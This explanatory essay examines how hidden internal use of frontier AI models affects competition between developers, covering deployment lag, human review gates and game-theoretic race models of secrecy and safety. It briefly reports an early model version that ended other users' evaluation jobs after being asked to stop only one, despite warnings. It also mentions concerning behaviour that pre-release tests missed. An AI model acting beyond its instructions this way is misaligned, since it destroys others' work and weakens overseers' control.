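# How hidden internal use of AI models affects competition between AI developers

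## Why rivals cannot tell who is ahead

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind usually give their newest large AI model to their own staff before they sell access to it. Staff use it to write code, run experiments and develop its successor, and for weeks or months outsiders do not know what it can do. Competitors therefore have to judge their own position from older models.

This practice is usually called internal deployment. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines it narrowly, as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition, which includes any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can use it too. The wider definition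 is better for studying competition, because a model keeps helping with research after its release.

### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on an enormous body of text (pretraining) and then trains it further to behave as a useful assistant (post-training). Engineers save versions called snapshots during training, and staff can start working with an early one before training ends. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, staff got an early version on February 24, 2026. On April 7, Anthropic published its test results and opened the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

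A model's deployment lag is the time between its first internal use and the point when outsiders can see what it does. For Mythos Preview, the lag was six weeks. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) gives "weeks or months" as the general range, and AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* puts the lag at months for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The lag may never end, because a developer can keep a model in-house for its whole working life, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out.

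Much of the lag before release is spent on safety testing, which delays customers' access to a model while the developer's own researchers can already use it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued that testing before release does not prevent harm from earlier internal use. A developer that tests for longer is being careful with the public, but it also hides its progress from rivals for longer unless it publishes results in the meantime.

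### How internal use speeds up research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides the building of a model into engineering and research. In engineering, Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain, because it measures lines of code, not their quality.

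Anthropic gives each new model the same task of making code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. People still mostly decide what is worth trying. In one safety project, Claude agents designed every experiment, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

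Apollo Research describes how these gains can compound. A company uses its best model to help with AI research, the research produces a better model, and the company then uses the better model to continue the research. The resulting speed-up is called internal acceleration.

A competitor that learned how productive Anthropic's staff were would still not know from that how fast the company was progressing. In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff put their output with Mythos Preview at around four times what they would manage without AI. The company estimated that this less than doubled its overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to try promising ideas at scale. It estimated that doubling progress this way would take a gain in output roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this conversion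 and guesses that about a fivefold acceleration of labour would be enough. The two measures of labour may not match exactly, but the estimates are still far apart.

### Human gates and what they cost

A human gate is a point where AI-driven research stops until a person checks or approves something. The smallest gate is permission for a single action, such as a coding agent running a risky command. Answering takes seconds, but an agent working overnight may have to wait until somebody comes back.

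If engineers merge several times as much code and people still read all of it, code review takes several times as long. Anthropic reports that human review "has become a new bottleneck". The company now also has an automated Claude reviewer read each proposed change. In a retrospective analysis, it found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

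A company must also decide which experiments to run and when to start a large training run. The resulting delay has no standard length. It includes the wait for a decision and any smaller trials the decision-makers want to see first. The queue of ideas grows when AI helps staff produce more of them than the company can pursue.

Testing before internal use is the safeguard whose delay is easiest to measure. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour window in which only a small group could use the model, while a team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen sets of checks. Research leadership reviewed the findings before other staff could use the model as an agent. Earlier models had no such wait. One day is short compared with a lag of six weeks, but the testing was also of limited use, because it missed the most concerning behaviour, which came to light only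 in later monitored use. Anthropic's own review found that the short window had encouraged testers to concentrate on the most blatant failures, so a better test might well take longer.

The last check on a model is the power to stop it once it is in use. In July 2026 OpenAI described an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests, causing a kind of delay that nobody can plan for.

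As AI speeds up the rest of a research cycle, review takes up a larger share of the time, and skipping it becomes much more tempting. By Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. Suppose a cycle takes ten days, eight of work and two of waiting for review. Dropping the review would make the cycle 1.25 times as fast. If AI cuts the eight days of work to one, the cycle takes three days, and dropping the review would make it three times as fast.

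Skipping it can also waste time. When a researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to end one evaluation job, the model ended all similar evaluations that other users were running, despite specific warnings to be careful.

### What a rival does not know

A developer may not know a competitor's current capability, its rate of progress, or whether it still requires human approval at certain steps. These three things are less closely linked than one might expect.

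A rival can set a lower bound on a competitor's capability, since the competitor's best model is presumably no worse than the best one it has shown. The competitor's current rate of progress is harder to estimate, because past releases only reflect its past pace. Anthropic had this problem even with full access to its own records. Any help that AI gave in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, and nobody had yet observed what Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors. A rival with only a list of release dates has much less information.

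Human review gates leave hardly any trace in a finished product. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose, among other things, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews and how long models typically run without human steering. A customer could not work out either from using the model. Governments also generally lack basic visibility into internal deployment, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026).

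A company's rate of progress also depends partly on how much checking it requires. A rival that notices unusually quick progress cannot tell whether the other company has a better model, more computing power, or fewer people checking the work. Partial information could make matters worse. Charnock and colleagues warn that public news of a large shift of computing power to internal use might lead competitors to accelerate their own AI research. Those competitors would know where the computing power was going, but not how far the work had progressed.

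### The arithmetic of lag and pace

Take a model that its developer releases three months after internal use begins. On release day outsiders see roughly where the developer stood three months earlier. At the old pace of research, the hidden gap is three months of progress. If the developer now works at twice that pace, the gap is six months of progress as the old pace would measure it, although the calendar delay has not changed. In general

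hidden gap = deployment lag × pace,

where pace is a multiple of the old rate, averaged over the lag. A pace of two is not far-fetched: METR's estimate for Anthropic in autumn 2026 was about that for well-specified tasks, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

The formula is rough. It overstates the gap if the developer keeps improving the model before release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It also describes only the day of release, when outsiders' information is most current. If the next model comes out three months later, the newest model outsiders can see just before that release is six months behind at the old pace, and twelve months behind at double the pace.

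A rival has to guess both the lag and the pace, and the errors multiply. If it believes the lag is between six weeks and three months and the pace is between one and two, the hidden gap could be anywhere from six weeks to six months.

The rival also has a hidden gap. If two developers are exactly level, each with a three-month lag and each working at the old pace, each will compare the model on its own servers with the newest one it can see from the other and conclude that it is three months ahead. A more careful developer would correct for the other's lag, but given the range of guesses above, its corrected position could be anywhere from a month and a half ahead to three months behind. A company could therefore believe that it is losing or that it is ahead.

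### What the uncertainty might do

One hypothesis, called pre-emptive loosening, is that a developer weakens its own human gates because a rival might be ahead, without evidence that it is. Each gate slows the developer down, and it cannot see whether the rival has kept its own gates. By the time it finds out, the gap could be too large to close. Anthropic describes a similar problem for a coordinated pause in AI development, saying that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous" and that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos.

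The definition is strict, though, and excludes many cases of loosening. It doesn't cover a company that cuts human code review because an automated reviewer finds more bugs, since that company, rightly or wrongly, isn't acting out of fear of a rival. It also doesn't cover a company that shortens its tests after a competitor releases a plainly better model, since that company is reacting to evidence.

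A second hypothesis is that a hidden lead, meaning an advantage in capability that rivals cannot observe, is hard for the leading company to use. This is two claims, because a lead has two different uses.

A company that is ahead could use its lead to be more cautious. It could keep slow gates in place, or limit capability growth to a rate that safety work can match, which is called pacing. But to do this with any confidence, it has to know that it is ahead, and it sees its rivals no better than they see it. If a company is three months ahead but thinks it may be three months behind, its lead gives it little reassurance.

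A company might also use its lead to gain an advantage over its rivals. To win customers, investors or political influence with a better model, it generally has to show somebody what the model can do, which partly reveals the lead. Research is the large exception, because a model can speed up work on its successor without anyone outside the company knowing. Apollo Research worries that a company could gain unprecedented economic and political power this way without being detected. If that is right, this half of the hypothesis fails and a hidden lead may be worth more than a visible one, though the claim about caution could still hold.

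Uncertainty about who is ahead may also change little. Developers might be moving as fast as they can for reasons that would remain even if they knew their rivals' progress, such as revenue or the wish to be first. Computing power might limit progress so tightly that dropping a gate gains almost nothing. Law may also restrict how far a developer can loosen its controls, whatever it believes about its rivals. Maheshwari and colleagues explain that statutes in California and New York and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI call for plans and reports on the risks of internal use.

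On this third view, human gates may still weaken, but they would weaken just as much if developers could all see each other's models. Distinguishing this view from pre-emptive loosening requires comparing what companies do when progress is hidden with what the same companies would do if it were visible. That comparison is easy to make in a mathematical model or an experiment, but very hard to make by observing the industry.

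## Models of a single safety choice made without knowing rivals' strength

In two mathematical models of a technology race, each team chooses once, at the same time as its rivals, how much safety to give up for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) compares the race when teams' strengths are hidden with the same race when they are visible, and finds that teams take the fewest risks when they know least. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changes the rule for who wins and finds that openness is often safer than secrecy.

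### The rules of the race

Armstrong and colleagues imagine several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes c as the speed at which a team could develop the technology if it took no precautions. Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum, µ, equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

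The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity and ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

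The higher the maximum capability µ, the more capability matters relative to dropping precautions. If µ is 0.5, a team that drops every precaution beats any team that keeps all of them. If µ is 4, capabilities vary so widely that dropping precautions rarely changes who wins.

The authors then look for a Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team could gain by changing its own choice alone.

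### How knowledge changes the equilibrium

In the no-information case, no team knows any capability, even its own, so all n teams choose the same safety level. Suppose one of them considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it, the difference between succeeding itself and watching a rival succeed. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

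s = µ / (e × n),

up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with full enmity and µ = 1, safety is 0.5 and so is the chance of disaster.

With public information, every team knows every team's capability. If the leader has a capability of 0.7 and its rival has 0.5, again at full enmity, the rival gets nothing if the leader succeeds, so it will cut its precautions as far as it must to win. With no precautions, the rival scores 0.5. The leader can keep a safety level of 0.2, equal to its lead, because its own score is then also 0.5, which the rival could match only by making a disaster certain. The chance of disaster is therefore 0.8, compared with 0.5 when no team knew any capabilities.

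The leader can choose more safety when enmity (e) is lower, because a trailing team would rather lose to a safe winner than win dangerously. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, so the same lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4 when e is 0.5.

Private information lies between these cases: each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability x then chooses

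s = x / (e × n − e + 1),

again up to 1. With two teams and full enmity this is half its capability, so the leader with 0.7 chooses 0.35 and the chance of disaster is 0.65. Learning that its rival stands at 0.5 would push that chance up to 0.8. Learning that the rival stands at only 0.1 would bring it down to 0.4.

Averaging over every possible pair of capabilities gives the overall risk. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster for two teams:

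| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The no-information case is the safest in every row. A team that knows nothing is cautious because it cannot tell whether cutting safety would win it the race or only add risk to a race it would have won anyway. A leader with public information knows exactly how much safety it can keep and still win, and in a close race that is very little. Public information is safer than no information only when the lead is above 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time when µ is 1.

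More information does not always mean more risk, however. In the first row, average risk is the same under private and public information, although secrecy changes the risk in particular races. A winner with capability x faces a rival whose capability could be anywhere between 0 and x, so its lead is x/2 on average. This is exactly the safety level it chooses when it cannot see the rival's capability.

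When µ is 2, public information is more dangerous than private information. Some leads are then larger than 1, and the leader can't use the excess to add safety because safety is capped at 1, so the lopsided races no longer make up for the close ones. The advantage of private information grows quickly as µ rises further. Under private information, a winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak, whereas under public information the top two teams only have to be close. At low enmity and low µ, as in the last row, private information is more dangerous.

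AI companies are closest to the private-information case, since they know more about their own strength than about their rivals'. The large drop in risk in the model, from 0.67 to 0.50, comes from teams not knowing their own capability, and internal deployment does not stop a company from knowing its own. Armstrong and colleagues defended the no-information case by arguing that AI researchers know their resources but not how hard AI is to build or which approach will work. That probably described researchers in 2013 better than it describes companies that measure how much their models contribute to research, though no company knows how far it still has to go.

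Having no information about capabilities lowers the risk of disaster by less when many teams compete. With five teams, full enmity and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 0.80 with no information and 0.83 with either private or public information.

In the private case with full enmity and µ = 1, both teams loosen safety pre-emptively, giving up at least half of their possible safety without any evidence about the other. But on average they would give up just as much if they knew each other's strength, so in this case competition is enough to cause the loss of safety even without secrecy.

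### Adding luck to the race

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the payoffs but let luck play a part. They describe two countries racing for a dangerous military technology, such as advanced AI. If one country's score is higher than the other's by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, whatever anyone does. As m rises without limit, the rule turns into the older one and the slightest lead wins for certain.

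Solving the model for the same three conditions shows that learning a rival's capability has two opposing effects. Countries that discover they are far apart compete less, since the weaker one has little hope of winning and the stronger one can be careful and still expect to win. Countries that discover they are close cut safety drastically, because a small edge could decide the race.

How large the second effect is depends on m. Consider two exactly level rivals who know they are level. If one lowers its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by about mε/4. At full enmity, this leads both to choose a safety level of 2/m, or complete safety if m is 2 or less. The table gives the results for level rivals and for a capability lead of 0.2, all with full enmity and public information:

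| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a score lead of 0.2 wins | Disaster, level rivals | Disaster, capability lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 77% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 98% | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| No limit | 100% | 1 | 0.80 |

The bottom row shows the results from Armstrong and colleagues' model, including the 0.8 from the earlier example. A modest amount of luck makes a close race much less dangerous, and at m = 2 the danger is almost gone.

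Emery-Xu and colleagues find that as luck plays a larger part in a race, safety improves more slowly under private information than when capabilities are public. This is because the risk under private information comes mainly from weak countries, which cut safety because they suspect they are behind. More luck makes a cut less useful to them, but it also makes them win more often. For µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, private information is more dangerous than public information until m reaches 6, and less dangerous above that. The no-information case is not more dangerous than private information at any value of m.

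### How far the two models disagree

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the 2023 paper, concludes that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. This restricts the older result, but the two models are closer than the restriction suggests. In both, the no-information case is the safest or joint safest of those compared with private information. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give about 0.49 for both private and public information. At those values, then, openness is harmful in races that are very decisive but still leave some room for luck, and the difference between public and private information shrinks to nothing as luck disappears.

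The disagreement depends mostly on the value of m for AI, which nobody has measured. At the crossover of 6, if two countries had an average capability gap and equal safety, the stronger one would win about 95% of the time. That is a lot of predictability for research that could still take an unexpected turn. But Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness where a technology is an iteration of an existing one, as much of frontier AI development seems to be.

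They also expect decisiveness to change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments had a much better idea of what a given effort would achieve. If AI follows the same path, openness would be safest early on and most dangerous near the end.

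In a plain-language summary of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues offer one piece of evidence from the AI industry. Leading AI companies regularly published their results and still invested significantly in safety research, which the older model would not predict. This evidence is weak, since companies may invest in safety because of customers, regulators or their own staff, and what they publish now lags behind what they use internally.

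The paper's historical cases are not much stronger. In 1957, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. In 1961, when the United States had 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that fear of being behind drove the American buildup, as their private-information case predicts. But the United States went from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 by 1965, after learning that it was ahead, so ignorance cannot explain most of the increase.

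The missile scare also rested on an overestimate of Soviet strength, which Soviet boasting encouraged. Both models assume that teams know the range their rivals' capabilities come from and that nobody bluffs. A company that consistently overestimates its competitors might loosen its human approval requirements much more than either model predicts.

The paper's example of the opposite case is the Soviet launch of the first satellite in October 1957. The launch was public, the United States was close behind, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite programme that he had been content to let proceed slowly. The first American satellite followed four months later. The example shows a visible rival speeding up a close race, but it is less clear how much safety the Americans gave up.

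### The cliff in the winning rule

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 post on the forum LessWrong, had already traced the problem to the rule that the highest score always wins. Under this rule, a team that is just behind can turn certain defeat into certain victory by giving up a tiny amount of safety, and the gain from winning always outweighs such a small loss of safety. The post points out that this happens even if the team would much rather lose to a rival than cause a disaster.

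Once the cliff is gone, a team has to compare two proportions. It should move effort from safety to speed only if

(proportional fall in its chance of being safe) ÷ (proportional rise in its chance of winning)

is smaller than the share of value it would lose if the rival won instead. Suppose that a team has an even chance of winning and a safety level of 0.8. A small cut would lower its safety to 0.76, a fall of 5%, and raise its chance of winning from 50% to 51%, a rise of 2%. The ratio is 2.5. The share of value at stake can't exceed 1, so the team should not make the cut, however much it dislikes its rival. If the same cut took it from an even chance to certain victory, the team would make it at once.

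The objection also explains why ignorance looked so helpful. The actual rule is all or nothing, but a team that doesn't know anyone's capability expects a small cut in safety to improve its odds only slightly. Luck would have the same effect. If real races already involve plenty of luck, ignorance adds no such benefit, and what remains is the harm it does by making weak teams fear the worst.

It is debatable how smooth the real contest is. A company that comes second in AI can still sell its products, which suggests a smooth contest. But a company would see something much more like a cliff if it believed that the first automated research system would leave every competitor permanently behind. Firms may still race under a smooth rule. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), extra speed raises a firm's chance of being first but doesn't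 guarantee it. Yet once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though reaching their goal has a negative expected value.

### Ignorance and luck are different things

Before the race, ignorance of a rival's capability and luck can look the same to a team, since both leave it unsure whether it will win. In the private case of the 2023 model, each country even considers the two as a sum of its rival's unknown capability and random noise. But if capability is the only uncertainty, the stronger team still wins, and disclosure would let everyone see that in advance. When luck also affects the outcome, the weaker and more reckless team sometimes wins, and disclosure cannot prevent this.

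Mixing them up leads to the wrong conclusion about secrecy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose between pausing work on superintelligence and racing towards it, where racing carries a 15% risk that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe. The paper describes its "technological uncertainty" as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in its equations one country always wins and this uncertainty only affects which one, so it works as luck.

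Luck has a large effect on when a country will pause. In a winner-take-all race between two evenly matched countries with the lower amount of luck considered, a country will join a rival's pause only if it thinks the harm from a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times the value of winning. Doubling the luck lowers this threshold to about 0.8. It also lowers the threshold for pausing alone, while the rival keeps racing, from 8.9 to 2.2.

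Roussel and colleagues conjecture, but have not modelled, that uncertainty about who is ahead would also make a pause easier. They cite Armstrong and colleagues, whose paper only partly supports this because its clearest safety gain came when teams did not know their own strength either. When teams know their own capability and only the rival's is hidden, secrecy can raise the risk, lower it or leave it unchanged.

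### What both models leave out

In a Nash equilibrium, each team correctly predicts how much safety its rivals will choose at any given capability, so no uncertainty remains about a rival's human approval steps. A company that wrongly believed its competitors had stopped reviewing AI-written code might well stop too, but neither model allows for this mistake.

Both basic models also assume that only the winner's AI is dangerous, whereas a company in third place can cause an accident with a model it uses only internally. Emery-Xu and colleagues tested a version in which the loser's precautions also affect the risk. Each country then benefits less from its own caution and is tempted to leave safety to the other. At full enmity with no information, countries choose half as much safety when both sides' precautions matter equally as when only the winner's matter, unless they were already choosing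 the maximum.

These models leave out research that speeds itself up. Each team's capability is set at random and never changes, and each unit of safety always lowers its score by one unit. With internal acceleration, dropping a human check today could bring forward every later AI model, not just the next one. Cutting corners would then bring a larger advantage, which is like lowering µ. For two teams at full enmity, halving µ from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of disaster from 0.67 to 0.83 under either private or public information. But a compounding advantage would also widen the gap between competitors, which is like raising µ and makes the race safer, so the net effect could be more risk or less. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calculates the incentive to race over an AI takeoff, a period of extremely fast progress, but keeps research shares fixed throughout.

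Emery-Xu and colleagues list further gaps in their model. Countries cannot choose to reveal their capability or spy on each other, although Soviet spying probably brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. Decisiveness stays the same throughout the race. Countries also cannot make agreements, so the model leaves out the benefit of using information to check that the other side is keeping its word.

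The largest omission in these models is time, because real developers choose again with every AI model they build, see some of what their rivals did and respond to it. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), technical knowledge grows by chance as the race goes on, so a country that starts behind can catch up or overtake. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a dynamic model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which a wider gap makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high, whereas they themselves find that a wider gap makes it less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that the question of whether rivals can see each other stop does not arise in a static race. In their own model, slow detection pushes development further.

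## Models in which rivals see each other's progress late

Developers that repeatedly choose how fast to move can restrain each other by threatening to speed up if any of them does. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race can't do this because they choose only once. The threat works only if the other developers find out in time that one has sped up.

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have worked out how late firms can learn of each other's progress and still show restraint. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published in September, firms can slow down and speed up at will, and each sees the other's models after a fixed delay. In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, a firm can only continue or stop permanently, and its rival learns that it has stopped after a random delay.

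### Two firms and a safety threshold

In the September paper, each of two firms chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so racing for half a unit of time adds half a unit of capability. A firm that pauses can resume at any time.

A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1 that the firms cannot increase. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing does not remove the hazard immediately, because models already in use stay dangerous until the threshold reaches their level of capability.

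Until a disaster happens, a firm earns profit at the rate

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

α measures how much a firm's own progress adds to its profit, and β measures how much its rival's progress reduces it. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Each firm maximises its expected profit, discounted at a rate r. It cares about a disaster only because its income would end. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would find restraint easier.

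In this model, a firm is pacing when its capability rises at speed g, along the threshold. The model contains no human gates, but one can picture a pacing firm as one that keeps them and a racing firm as one that has dropped them.

### Three levels of danger

Suppose for now that each firm sees the other's capability without delay, and that the hazard is a constant h anywhere above the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow at the rate α − β, but they face the hazard. If both pace, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but they avoid the hazard. Pacing is therefore better for both when h is greater than (1 − g)(α − β).

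A firm loses more if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. Its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α, and the rival does not offset any of this loss by slowing too. Slowing alone is worthwhile only if h exceeds (1 − g)α and the firm is ahead. If the rival is ahead, the danger continues anyway.

In one example, Fudenberg and Koh set α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, which puts the two cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. They look for Markov perfect equilibria, in which firms act only on current capabilities and the current threshold. No firm could do better by changing its plan from any position, including positions that would never arise if every firm followed its plan.

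When the hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. A firm that races never falls behind a rival that started level with it, so it can secure at least the payoff of an open race, whatever the rival does. When the hazard is this low, that payoff is higher than the payoff from pacing.

When the danger is equivalent to a constant hazard between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with an equivalent hazard of 0.9 and a leader that is 0.1 ahead of a rival that always races. The leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its starting profit if it races too, and 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up and then races.

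When this value is above 1, a leader would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did, so pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Both firms see everything in these three cases, so secrecy cannot explain any racing. At low risk they race because racing is in each firm's interest, and at medium risk they may race because each expects the other to. This fits the view that hidden progress changes little, at least for part of the range of risk.

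Visibility affects how firms reach a paced state when they start out unequal. In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind races until it catches up. If safety is not too far behind, the leader waits for the follower, because it knows the follower will slow down once they are level. If progress were hidden, the leader might not know it was ahead, and the follower might not know when it had caught up.

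Firms also wait for safety to catch up only when they are slightly past the safe level. With a hazard of 0.75 and the other values as before, the paper's formulas imply that two tied firms prefer racing to waiting once they are about 0.04 above the threshold, a gap that safety would close in less than a tenth of a unit of time. In this model, then, pacing is much easier to maintain than to restore, and an industry already well past the safe level has little prospect of restoring it.

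### How a secret racer gains a lasting lead

Fudenberg and Koh then add a deployment lag, L. A new model stays inside the firm for exactly L units of time, during which it earns nothing, creates no danger and is invisible to the rival. The firms start level and have both been pacing.

The firms deter each other from racing by following a rule that game theorists call a grim trigger. A firm paces as long as it has always paced and everything it has seen of its rival is consistent with pacing. Otherwise it races forever.

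Suppose one firm secretly starts racing at time 0. Until time L, its rival sees only models from before the change, so the rival keeps pacing and loses ground at the rate 1 − g. At time L the first model from the secret race comes out, and the rival starts racing too. By then the secret racer is ahead by

L × (1 − g).

The rival cannot close this gap, because both firms are now moving at top speed. The models the rival builds after time L come out only after time 2L, so between L and 2L the secret racer sells better models while the rival is still releasing what it built while pacing. From then on, the secret racer earns more than it would in a level race for as long as the race lasts, but it loses the safe future in which both firms pace.

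Whether this bargain is attractive depends on the hazard. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing. If it is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, because the danger alone deters secret racing and the firms need no threat. Hidden progress matters only between the two cutoffs, where pacing survives if the lag is no longer than a maximum, L\*.

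A short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both firms start even and each expects the other to race, racing is an equilibrium at every lag, even when the hazard is high. A firm that slowed down alone would fall behind without making anyone safer, because its rival's models would keep the danger just as high. The paper rules out racing at high hazard only under the stricter Markov test, which also covers what a firm would do if it were ahead.

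### How long a lag is too long

The cutoff L\* is the lag at which secret racing becomes as profitable as pacing. With a constant hazard h, the paper's formula for the secret racer's payoff reduces to

B(L) = 1/a − exp(−aL) × (1/a − 1/b),

where a = r − α + βg + h and b = r − α + β + h.

The two fractions are easy to interpret. 1/b is the payoff from an open race, and 1/a is the payoff from racing against a rival that never notices. As the lag gets longer, the secret racer's payoff climbs from the first value towards the second. Pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), so L\* is the solution of

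B(L\*) = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, pacing is worth 0.4. At a hazard of 0.75, a is 2.25 and b is 2.75, so an open race is worth 0.364 and racing unnoticed forever is worth 0.444. The secret racer's payoff equals 0.4 when exp(−2.25 × L) is 0.55, which gives a cutoff lag of about 0.27. The table gives cutoffs for other hazards. All the cutoffs are calculated from the paper's formula, and Fudenberg and Koh do not report them.

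| Hazard (h) | Payoff from an open race | Payoff from racing unnoticed for ever | Longest lag at which pacing survives (L\*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.444 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.334 | 0.402 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.400 | no limit |

A lag of 0.27 gives the secret racer a lead of only 0.13 units of capability. Once both firms are racing, this lead raises the secret racer's profit about 14% above that of a firm in a level race. This modest advantage is enough to make cheating worthwhile because an open race is not much worse than pacing. When the danger is greater, a firm needs a larger lead before cheating is worthwhile, so pacing can continue under a longer lag.

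The longest tolerable lag also depends heavily on g, the speed of safety work. At a hazard of 0.75, increasing g from 0.5 to 0.6 lengthens this lag from 0.27 to 0.83, while lowering g to 0.4 shortens it to 0.11. Faster safety work lets pacing firms grow faster and reduces the lead that a secret racer can build in a given time. Firms can also tolerate a longer lag when they are more patient. With g at 0.5, halving the discount rate to 1.5 lengthens the tolerable lag to 0.63.

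These cutoffs can't be compared directly with the six weeks for which Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview in-house, because the unit of time has no fixed length. If the unit were a year, 0.27 and 0.61 would be about three and seven months, and a six-week lag would be short enough for restraint to last. But a discount rate of 3 a year would mean that a firm valued profit a year away at only 5% of profit today. Nobody has measured the hazard or the speed of safety work in these terms either. The calculation does show that a fairly small change in any of these values can turn a harmless lag into one that ends restraint.

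Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress early, for example to an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with ongoing access to the developer). In their model, this helps only when danger is in the middle range and the firms also settle on pacing.

### Secret racing is not the same as fear of being behind

Longer secrecy makes restraint harder in the lag model, but this does not confirm the hypothesis of pre-emptive loosening, because no firm in the model races out of fear that it is behind. In equilibrium, each firm correctly predicts what its rival is doing in private. Whether both are pacing or both are racing, each knows that the other's hidden models are level with its own.

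The first firm to stop pacing does so to gain a lead. The other firm responds after seeing an AI model that its rival could not have built while pacing. Racing is then its best choice whatever it believes about the rival's other hidden work, so beliefs about a hidden lead do not affect the race that follows.

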